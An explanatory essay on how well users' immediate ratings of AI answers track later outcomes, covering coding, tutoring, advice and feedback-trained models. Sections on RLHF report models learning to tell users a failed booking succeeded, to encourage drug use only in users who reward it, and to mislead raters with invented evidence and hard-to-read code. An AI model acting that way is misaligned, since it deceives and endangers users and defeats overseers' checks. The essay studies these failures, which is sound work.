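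A sycophantic AI can also do harm outside the conversation, and a rough calculation shows why even a small harm could matter. Suppose the AI makes each of 12 20-minute conversations one point more pleasant on a seven-point scale. That is a gain of one point for 4 hours. If the person spends two hours a day with other people, a fall of 0.19 points in satisfaction with their social life over the same three weeks applies to 42 hours. Multiplying points by hours gives a gain of 4 and a loss of about 8. The durations and the one-point gain are invented, and satisfaction with one's social life may not be comparable with pleasure in a chat, so the result could easily go the other way. Someone with nobody else to talk to would lose much less.

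It seems right to count feeling understood as part of an answer's value, at least where the person wanted it and would still want it if they knew how readily the assistant agrees. That doesn't make it evidence about the advice. People can rate the two separately when asked, but a single thumbs up would hide the difference. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. They rated the sycophantic one 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for making them feel validated and capable. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was 0.07, which could be chance.

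## Measured results: ratings set against work, learning and well-being

Someone who rates practical advice separately from comfort is still giving an opinion. To check it, researchers need an independent measure, such as the time a task took, an exam mark or a well-being questionnaire that never mentions the assistant. A few trials have collected both ratings and independent measures, several of them in programming, where people finish tasks within hours and can test the result.

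### Accepted suggestions and finished tasks

In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The others had one of several models, which either answered questions in a chat window or suggested code as the participant typed.

Accepting a suggested line of code is much like giving a first rating, because the programmer usually glances at the line and decides before running it. At the end, participants also rated how helpful the model was from 1 to 10. People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average.

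| Model | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness | Time per task, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | 4.2 | 10 seconds longer |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | 3.3 | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 5.1 | 78 seconds shorter |

Users of CodeLlama-34b finished tasks more than a minute faster than users of the smaller CodeLlama-7b, but they accepted fewer suggestions and rated the model less helpful. A company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked CodeLlama-7b, which saved no time.

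The evidence for this reversal is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between 5% and 9% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19), and so could the 64 seconds that CodeLlama-34b saved (p = 0.12). The larger model had a clearer advantage among people who used the chat window. They were 22.8% faster with it than with the smaller model, but they copied code from the two models' messages about equally often. GPT-3.5 also came first on every measure, so ratings did identify the best of the three models.

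Participants' comments suggest why they disliked the larger model. More than half of those who commented on its code suggestions complained that it lacked context, and some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In the chat window it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the others. These problems are annoying but may waste little time. Acceptance rates also don't measure how useful each accepted suggestion is, so a model with a lower rate can save more time overall. Suppose a programmer sees 100 suggestions from each model and loses a second on every one they reject. If they accept 5 from the larger model and each saves a minute, they gain 300 − 95 = 205 seconds. If they accept 9 from the smaller model and each saves 20 seconds, they gain 180 − 91 = 89 seconds.

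Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b. This pattern fits the time measurements better than the acceptance rates do, though programmers may just have been choosier about what they accepted from CodeLlama-34b. Even so, checking what people keep after a minute is easy and seems to give a better signal than their first reaction.

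### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People can also misjudge AI help after using it for weeks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

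Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The developers could generally tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long the tasks took. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way.

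A shopper can see that a television lacks 8K resolution, and a programmer can see that a patch crashes on refunds, but nobody can see the 11 minutes they would have saved by working alone. This weakness is separate from hindsight bias and poor memory, and asking sooner would not fix it. Ratings given after use should therefore be more reliable for faults users can see directly than for benefits that depend on a comparison.

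Screen recordings offer a possible explanation for the mistake. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's work. That may have felt quicker because it was less tiring. Some developers said that AI made the work easier, although the evidence on this was mixed. If it did, they could reasonably have liked the tool even though the work took longer, but they would still have misjudged the time.

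The trial was small and the setting was difficult for AI. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which were large and had strict standards. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), by contrast, programmers had to write a simple web server as fast as possible. Becker and colleagues report that those with AI were 56% faster.

### Did the developers turn out to be right?

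The slowdown found in METR's first trial no longer holds for AI coding tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. Those ten took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

The real time savings are probably larger, because developers kept some of the tasks best suited to AI out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20.

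Leaving out a few such tasks can greatly lower the measured saving. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and two that take 20 hours each. AI saves 10% on the short tasks and cuts each long one to 2 hours. The total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submits only the short tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but regards its own data as very weak evidence of how much more. Measures of output also point to large gains:

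- METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of its staff completed AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, but treats this as an upper limit on their gain in productivity.
- Epoch AI, a research group, looked at days on which people contributed to the code of OpenAI's Codex. A small but growing share of those days produced work that, by AI models' estimates, would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.
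- Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled its researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

The belief that AI saves time was false for these developers in early 2025 but is probably true for most of them now. They would have given the tools good ratings in both years, so a company could not have used the ratings to tell whether the tools were saving time.

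Another difficulty is deciding what the rating should measure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked about both speed and value. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for value were that it made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The two can differ because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easy. For example, a researcher might be delighted to build an interactive dashboard with AI in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

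Even the lower estimates may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when Becker and colleagues' trial was under way. The trial's participants were mostly different people doing different work, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

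METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made them more accurate. It might instead have made them too cautious.

### Practice marks and exam marks

A student who asks an assistant for help with an exercise may want to finish it, learn the method, or both. An answer that helps with one goal can hurt the other, and the student will notice the finished exercise first.

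In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving away the answer. A third group had only their books and notes. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

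| Help during practice | Practice marks, compared with no AI | Exam marks, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam, but they did not think that they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used the hints wrongly thought they had done better.

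Bastani and colleagues think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch, often by asking for the solution. A student who copies out a correct solution to a quadratic equation could fairly give the answer a thumbs up if the aim was to hand in the homework. But after a month of copying, the student may be unable to solve such an equation alone, and will probably not connect that difficulty with any particular answer.

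Like the developers, the students had nothing to compare their results with. A student who gets 50% in an exam does not know that they would have got 60% after practising alone.

Students' approval and their learning can also go together. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students at Harvard take one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in class, where they worked on problems with instructors' help. The students learned more from the AI lesson, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated. The researchers designed the tutor to take students through a problem one step at a time. They tested students soon after each lesson, so the results do not show how much the students remembered by the end of the year.

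Favourable ratings in these two trials accompanied outcomes ranging from better learning to no gain to worse learning. Learning seems to depend on whether the student still has to do the thinking. A short test without the assistant would measure that, but a rating of how helpful an answer was does not.

### Advice that people follow

There is rarely a test of whether personal advice was good, so Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, measured people's general well-being instead. They had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about a hobby or interest. Participants answered questions about their mood, sleep, health and social life before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and again two to three weeks later.

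At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed hobbies and also received suggestions. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice. Yet those who had discussed a problem had no better well-being than the control group. Their well-being was slightly worse immediately after the conversation, as might be expected after 20 minutes spent discussing a problem, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

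Straight after the conversation, participants also rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to themselves and to others, and their intention to follow it. Intention was the best predictor of whether they later reported following the advice, and each extra point roughly doubled the odds. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them.

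Once these other ratings were taken into account, how valuable people thought the advice was did not predict whether they followed it. People who valued the advice presumably intended to follow it, so the question about intention may already have captured most of the information in the value rating. The result suggests that "Will you do this?" is a more useful question than "Was this valuable?" for a developer who wants to know what users will do next.

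Luettgau and colleagues compared people's first ratings of the advice with whether they followed it, but not with changes in their well-being. We therefore can't tell whether the people who rated the advice highly were the ones it helped.

Without the control group, the later results would probably have misled a company into concluding that its advice worked. Participants who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher, on a five-point scale of how much better it made them feel, than participants who had not. Their well-being had also improved more. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about hobbies gave ratings that were higher by the same amount, and their well-being improved at least as much. Perhaps people who act on suggestions are more motivated in the first place, or like to report good news.

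The advice may have been useful even though it produced no lasting gain in well-being scores. The score combined 90 questions about life in general, and could easily miss a benefit such as getting a suspicious mole checked or asking for a pay rise. The control group may also have received something useful, since a suggestion to join a running club may do as much good as advice on sleeping better. And one 20-minute conversation is unlikely to change how satisfied someone is with their life.

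Raters might judge better if a company asked them directly about long-term benefit. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When AI Gives Advice*, using 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum on self-discipline. People with experience of giving advice, including teachers, coaches and counsellors, compared popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI replies, and preferred them more strongly when asked which would do the most good in the long run.

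In a second study, raters put human replies that an AI had revised first for overall effectiveness, but put revised GPT-4o replies first for long-term benefit. So raters seem to use a different standard when asked about the future. But they were only predicting what would benefit someone else, and Kumar and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became more disciplined.

### Approval that matched later progress

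First ratings matched later results more closely in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*. Straight after the session in this trial, a chatbot had the highest recommendation scores, followed by a questionnaire and then no support. Two weeks later, people's average ratings of their progress towards their career goals were in the same order, at 3.45 with the chatbot, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support on a seven-point scale.

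The first ratings were less accurate about the size of the differences. The chatbot's lead over the questionnaire was 0.52 standard deviations in recommendation scores but only 0.08 in progress, and the difference in progress could be due to chance. Its lead over no support was reliable on both measures. A developer going by the ratings would have been right that the chatbot was better than nothing, but might have wasted money replacing a questionnaire that worked about as well.

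Individual ratings also predicted later progress to some extent, with a correlation of 0.30 between recommendation scores and progress. If we pick two participants at random, the one who gave the higher score would also have made more progress about 60% of the time, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. That is a poor basis for judging one person's result. The correlation may also reflect the person more than the help they received, because a keen employee might both praise the session and work harder afterwards.

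Progress was self-reported, which matters more than usual here because people who had used the chatbot felt more answerable to someone for their progress. That feeling may have made them work harder, but it could also have made them reluctant to admit that they had done nothing. Counting completed applications or courses would have been a stronger test.

In some cases first ratings are lower than later ones. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. One version of the AI had access to earlier conversations, another had information from a survey about the person, and a third had neither. Ratings of usefulness rose by about 0.14 points a day with all three versions, or nearly 0.6 points by the fifth day. The analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, so dissatisfied users dropping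 out can't explain the rise.

Ratings may have risen because people learned to ask better questions or found that the previous day's advice had worked. But people also felt closer to the AI each day and may have rated it more generously for that reason. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure independently whether the advice helped anyone's relationships. The results therefore show that a first rating can be lower than a later one, but not which was more accurate.

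In this trial, people were less willing after one session to take advice from either personalised version than from the ordinary one, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day. The version with memory had nothing to remember in the first session, and the researchers suggest that its instructions about how to personalise may have caused the difference. If so, a developer who tested memory with single conversations would be measuring people's reaction to those instructions, and could abandon the feature before it had any effect.

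The table lists the first judgments beside the later measures. The school students gave no rating on first reading, so the table uses their own view of what they had learned.

| Domain | First judgment | Later measure | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programming tasks (Mozannar and colleagues) | People accepted more suggestions from CodeLlama-7b than from CodeLlama-34b | Tasks took less time with CodeLlama-34b | No, but the evidence is weak |
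| Open-source projects, early 2025 (Becker and colleagues) | Developers expected to take 24% less time | They took 19% more | No |
| School mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | Users of the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less | Their exam marks were 17% lower | No |
| University physics (Kestin and colleagues) | Students felt more engaged with the AI tutor | They learned more | Yes |
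| Personal advice (Luettgau and colleagues) | Some people intended to follow the advice more than others | Those people followed it more often | Yes for behaviour, unknown for well-being |
| Career goals (*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*) | The chatbot scored above the questionnaire and no support | Progress was better than with no support, and similar to the questionnaire | Partly |
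| Relationship advice (Akbulut and colleagues) | People found the AI fairly useful on the first day | They found it more useful by the fifth | First rating lower, with no independent measure |

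## Training and deployment: what follows when first ratings are optimised

Training an assistant on first ratings can raise those ratings without making the assistant more useful, as happened in the simulated shop. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

### Picking the best of 16 answers

In best-of-N sampling, an assistant might draft 16 answers to the tenant's question about the deposit, and a reward model would pick the one with the highest predicted rating. The effect is similar to that of RLHF, because both favour the highest-scoring of the answers the model might have written anyway.

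Let each answer's rating be R = V + S. V is its later value, as before, but S now covers everything else in the rating, so it includes wrong predictions as well as liking for surface features. Suppose that V and S both follow bell curves, and that V has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the later value of the pick will exceed that of a random answer by:

1.766 × (covariance of V and R) / (standard deviation of R)

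On average, the highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The covariance of V and R measures how strongly they rise together. It equals the variance of V, which is 1, plus the covariance of V and S.

If S also has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to V, the covariance of V and R is 1 and the standard deviation of R is √2. The pick therefore gains 1.766/√2 = 1.25 in later value, about 70% of the 1.77 that a perfect judge of V would gain.

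If the standard deviation of S is 2, S accounts for 80% of the variance in ratings. The pick still gains 1.766/√5 = 0.79, so even ratings this poor are much better than choosing at random.

If the more appealing answers also tend to be less valuable, with a correlation of −0.6 between V and S, the covariance of V and S is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2. The covariance of V and R is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and the standard deviation of R is √(1 + 4 − 2.4) = 1.61. The gain from the pick is 1.766 × (−0.2)/1.61 = −0.22, so the tenant would do better with a random answer.

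| Standard deviation of S | Correlation of V and S | Change in rating | Change in later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +2.50 | +1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | +3.95 | +0.79 |
| 2 | −0.6 | +2.85 | −0.22 |

The rating goes up in every row, and more in the harmful case than in the most beneficial one, so a developer who sees only ratings can't tell which row they are in. Optimising harder for ratings doesn't help either, because picking the best of 100 answers instead of 16 would increase the loss in the last row from 0.22 to 0.31.

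For selection to do harm, the correlation has to be below −1 divided by the standard deviation of S. If S varies twice as much as V, that means below −0.5. If S varies no more than V, no correlation is low enough. So inaccurate ratings reduce the benefit of selection but don't make it harmful by themselves. Harm requires appeal to trade off against value, and fairly strongly. (Real ratings may not follow bell curves, in which case a few answers with extreme scores could change the result.)

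### When appeal competes with value

A friendly opening sentence does the tenant almost no harm, so it could raise S without lowering V. But appeal and value trade off when the pleasing answer rules out the useful one. For example, an assistant can't both promise the tenant a win and explain that the case depends on the inventory.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied a trade-off of this kind, between agreeing with a user's mistake and correcting it. They proved that best-of-N sampling makes a model agree more often if its agreeing answers tend to rank high in reward. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with the mistake and half correct it. If all the answers are ranked by reward from 0 to 1, and the agreeing ones average 0.6 and the correcting ones 0.4, then the higher-scoring of two sampled answers will agree with the user 2 ×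 0.5 × 0.6 = 60% of the time.

The effect is much smaller if the model rarely agrees with the mistake initially. If 2% of its answers do so, the same difference of 0.2 in average rank would raise the share to only 2.8%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or an unjustified "Are you sure?". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The endorsing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made the model agree more often on those prompts and less often on the others.

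These reward models favoured the truth on most prompts, which is mildly reassuring, but a user with a mistaken belief can't tell whether their prompt is one of the exceptions. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that rewards would favour agreement more if people rated answers to their own prompts, because a rater who shares the mistake will see the correction as an error. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users would be more worrying than the votes of hired raters.

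The trade-off can also arise because the user cannot see what the assistant did. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to travel.

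In another setting, simulated users discussed harmful temptations, such as drug use, with an assistant that acted as a therapist. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging them, it learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their personality. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would find about one such user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase.

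Language models played the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people reward harmful encouragement. It does show that a model can learn to give such encouragement even when few users reward it. An average rating across all users would then hardly reveal the harm to those few.

### More approval without more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects real raters' judgements in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to check each answer against the passage, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to check each program. Raters earned more when they judged correctly, so they were probably more careful than someone who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down after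 a first reading.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

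The models' accuracy barely changed. Raters judging the reading model trained with the task's own reward model did worse than chance. The model's arguments had become more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all the tests that a rater wrote. That isn't very surprising, since the programming model was rewarded in training for passing the two simplest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because raters in a pilot study also relied on a few simple tests.

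When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the problem came from the original rewards rather than from training in general.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far the results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training code cut each passage so short that about 86% to 88% of the reading questions became unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage. The reading model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

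They then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

This is good evidence that the original experiment exaggerated the problem, at least for reading with the Arena-based reward model, the only one of the three settings that Chandna and colleagues retested. They did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often the new model's wrong answers would have fooled people. Their results also don't change the finding that the original raters approved 70% of the wrong answers even though they could see the passages. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

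The two experiments suggest that a model is more likely to learn to make its answers look correct when it has no good way to get them correct. Stronger models can answer more questions correctly, so the answers that please users should more often be the ones that help them. But users often leave out essential facts. The tenant's question, which doesn't include the inventory, is like one of the shortened passages. Unlike Wen and colleagues' model, an assistant can ask for the missing fact, but it will learn to do so only if the training rewards asking.

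### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to limit the problem, and started restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, OpenAI published a more detailed explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

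The selection arithmetic shows how a change in the mixture could do this. In the harmful case, picking the best of 16 answers by rating lost 0.22. If the developer adds a second signal that measures V with an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1, and weights both signals equally, the pick gains 0.69. If the second signal gets only a fifth of the weight of the ratings, the gain falls to zero, and with any less weight it becomes a loss. Whether the ratings do harm can therefore depend on the mixture, even if users rate answers in exactly the same way.

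First ratings also failed as a test of whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

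The evidence about release is stronger than the evidence about training. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. User feedback also helped convince the company to withdraw the update within days, so at least some users noticed a problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether thumbs or written complaints were more informative.

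OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction but didn't explain how it would measure this. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, offer some users an early trial, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even if users in trials liked it. OpenAI can block a release this way without more reliable ratings, as long as it is willing to overrule the ones it has.

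### Thumbs on Claude conversations

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude show a similar preference in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. In a typical conversation that could distort beliefs, the assistant confirms a user's suspicion that colleagues are spying on them.

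Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of all conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a thumbs up more often than average, and the researchers found this pattern consistently across subjects.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written or coached them to write, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of such actions got far fewer thumbs up than average. But conversations in which users had adopted a false belief got more thumbs up than average. Most of those users still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain.

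The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified these conversations by the user's expressions of regret. Someone who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs up. The contrast is still useful because a rating can record a bad outcome if the user recognises it and returns to the same conversation, but not if the user never finds out.

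An answer can also have the potential to distort without doing harm. In one of Sharma and colleagues' test cases, somebody with a report due at 5 pm hasn't eaten all day and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells them to eat, take a break and work for 45 minutes, which the researchers' method counts as taking over the decision. The other also suggests eating first, but leaves the decision to them. The reward model scored the firm answer higher, and many people in that situation would probably prefer it too. Some of the extra thumbs up may also have gone to good advice.

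Sharma and colleagues also wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit answers that support a distortion, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then picked the best answers according to a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Stronger selection did not substantially change the share of answers that supported a distortion. So a reward model with broader aims did not favour these answers as strongly as users' thumbs-up ratings might lead us to expect, but it did not correct the problem either.

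### Who clicks, and regret that nobody reports

Users choose whether to give a thumbs up or down, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In the Claude data, the share of ratings that were thumbs up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Claude may have become more useful, but the mix of people and conversations also changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people click to report them, and personal conversations make up more of the remaining ratings. This could raise the share of thumbs up even if no individual conversation improved.

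Regret is especially likely to go unrecorded, because it usually comes after the conversation is over. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant drafted for them. Before sending it, 80 of them press thumbs up and 20 press thumbs down. Later, 600 people regret sending the message, but only 2% of these, or 12 people, return to press thumbs down. If those 12 had not rated the draft before, the company will see 80 thumbs up and 32 thumbs down, which is 71% approval, even though 60% of the people who sent the message regretted it.

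The numbers are invented, but users rarely report regret in the chats. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actions that conflicted with the user's values in 0.018% (about 270 conversations) and signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. They think both figures are probably too low, because many people will never notice the harm or mention it to the assistant.

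Good outcomes can also go unreported. A tenant who recovers £900 because answer B sent them to find the inventory has little reason to reopen the chat and praise the answer. If they gave the question a thumbs down when they first read it, that rating will remain in the data.

### Rewards that look further ahead

Developers can reduce the trade-off by penalising features that raters overvalue. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, describes a training recipe that subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose a similar penalty for agreeing with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making the model agree more often. If the original model agreed in 50% of its answers and training would raise this to 60%, the penalty would keep it at 50%.

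They proved that this is the smallest change to the trained model that achieves the goal, but did not train a model with it. The penalty also requires reliably detecting agreement, which is harder to measure than length. "The landlord has no claim" clearly agrees with the tenant, but an answer that only discusses the landlord's weak points could have the same effect. In training, the model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

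Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data has a similar weakness. Williams and colleagues found that this helped in some settings, but in others the trained model learned subtler forms of manipulation. Checking facts may not be enough either, because a checker that tests only whether each sentence is true would miss paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In a shopping task that used Liang and colleagues' measure of utility, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that paltering did more harm to buyers' decisions after RLHF than before.

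Other methods change when the rating happens. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed labels based on simulated future turns of the conversation. This could help answer B, which looks unhelpful until the tenant replies. For the deposit question, the procedure might go as follows:

1. The assistant writes answer A, which gives advice at once, and answer B, which asks about the inventory.
2. A simulated tenant replies to B. In one version they signed an inventory that lists the carpet as clean, and in another there is no inventory.
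3. The assistant writes its advice for each version.
4. A rater compares that advice with answer A, and the developer uses the result as the label for the original choice between A and B.

If the rater scores A 5 out of 7 and scores the advice that follows B 6 out of 7, B wins, even if B alone would have scored only 3. One weakness is that a simulated tenant always replies, whereas a real one may close the chat. Another is that the rater still judges the final advice by reading it, so confident or flattering advice could win at the end of the exchange instead of the beginning.

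*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to longer conversations with multi-turn rewards. A developer can simulate several ways a conversation might continue after a reply, score each complete conversation, and give the reply the average score. Suppose three continuations of answer B score 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, the last because the simulated tenant gives up. B's reward is then 6. If the continuations of answer A score 6, 5 and 4, its reward is 5, so training will favour B. The developer can also subtract a penalty for each extra message, so that the assistant doesn't learn to ask needless questions.

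This takes much more computation than scoring one answer. Three continuations with four further replies each require 12 extra replies from the assistant, plus the simulated user's messages. The result also depends on how closely the simulated user resembles real ones, who may be less patient or may not know the answer to a question. The score is still given at the end of the conversation, months before the tribunal's ruling. Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, also simulates the outcome.

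A developer can avoid simulation by recording what people do with an answer, such as whether they keep suggested code. A coding tool can save each suggestion, check after a set time how much of it is still in the program, and reward the model for what remains. In Mozannar and colleagues' programming trial, how much suggested code people kept after a minute was more closely related to the time they saved than how much they first accepted was.

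People don't always keep code because it is good. A patch that crashes on refunds will stay in place until someone requests a refund. A programmer may also keep a confusing function because they are afraid to change it, so a model trained on whether code is kept might learn to write code that is hard to remove. Good code can also be removed because the customer changed their mind. Waiting longer before checking whether code was kept would reveal more faults, but would also leave more time for unrelated changes.

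The signal is even less useful for personal advice, where the nearest equivalent to keeping code is sending a message as the assistant wrote it. Some of the Claude users who regretted their messages had sent them unchanged.

Any of these signals can also become a target, so it makes sense to keep at least one measure out of training. For example, a company could survey a random sample of users a month after they asked for advice, and use their answers only to choose between versions of the assistant. The sample would include people who never click thumbs up or down, although many of them would not reply. The survey would also be slow and imprecise. If 150 people replied about each of two versions, and about half were satisfied, a difference of less than 11 percentage points could easily be due to chance.
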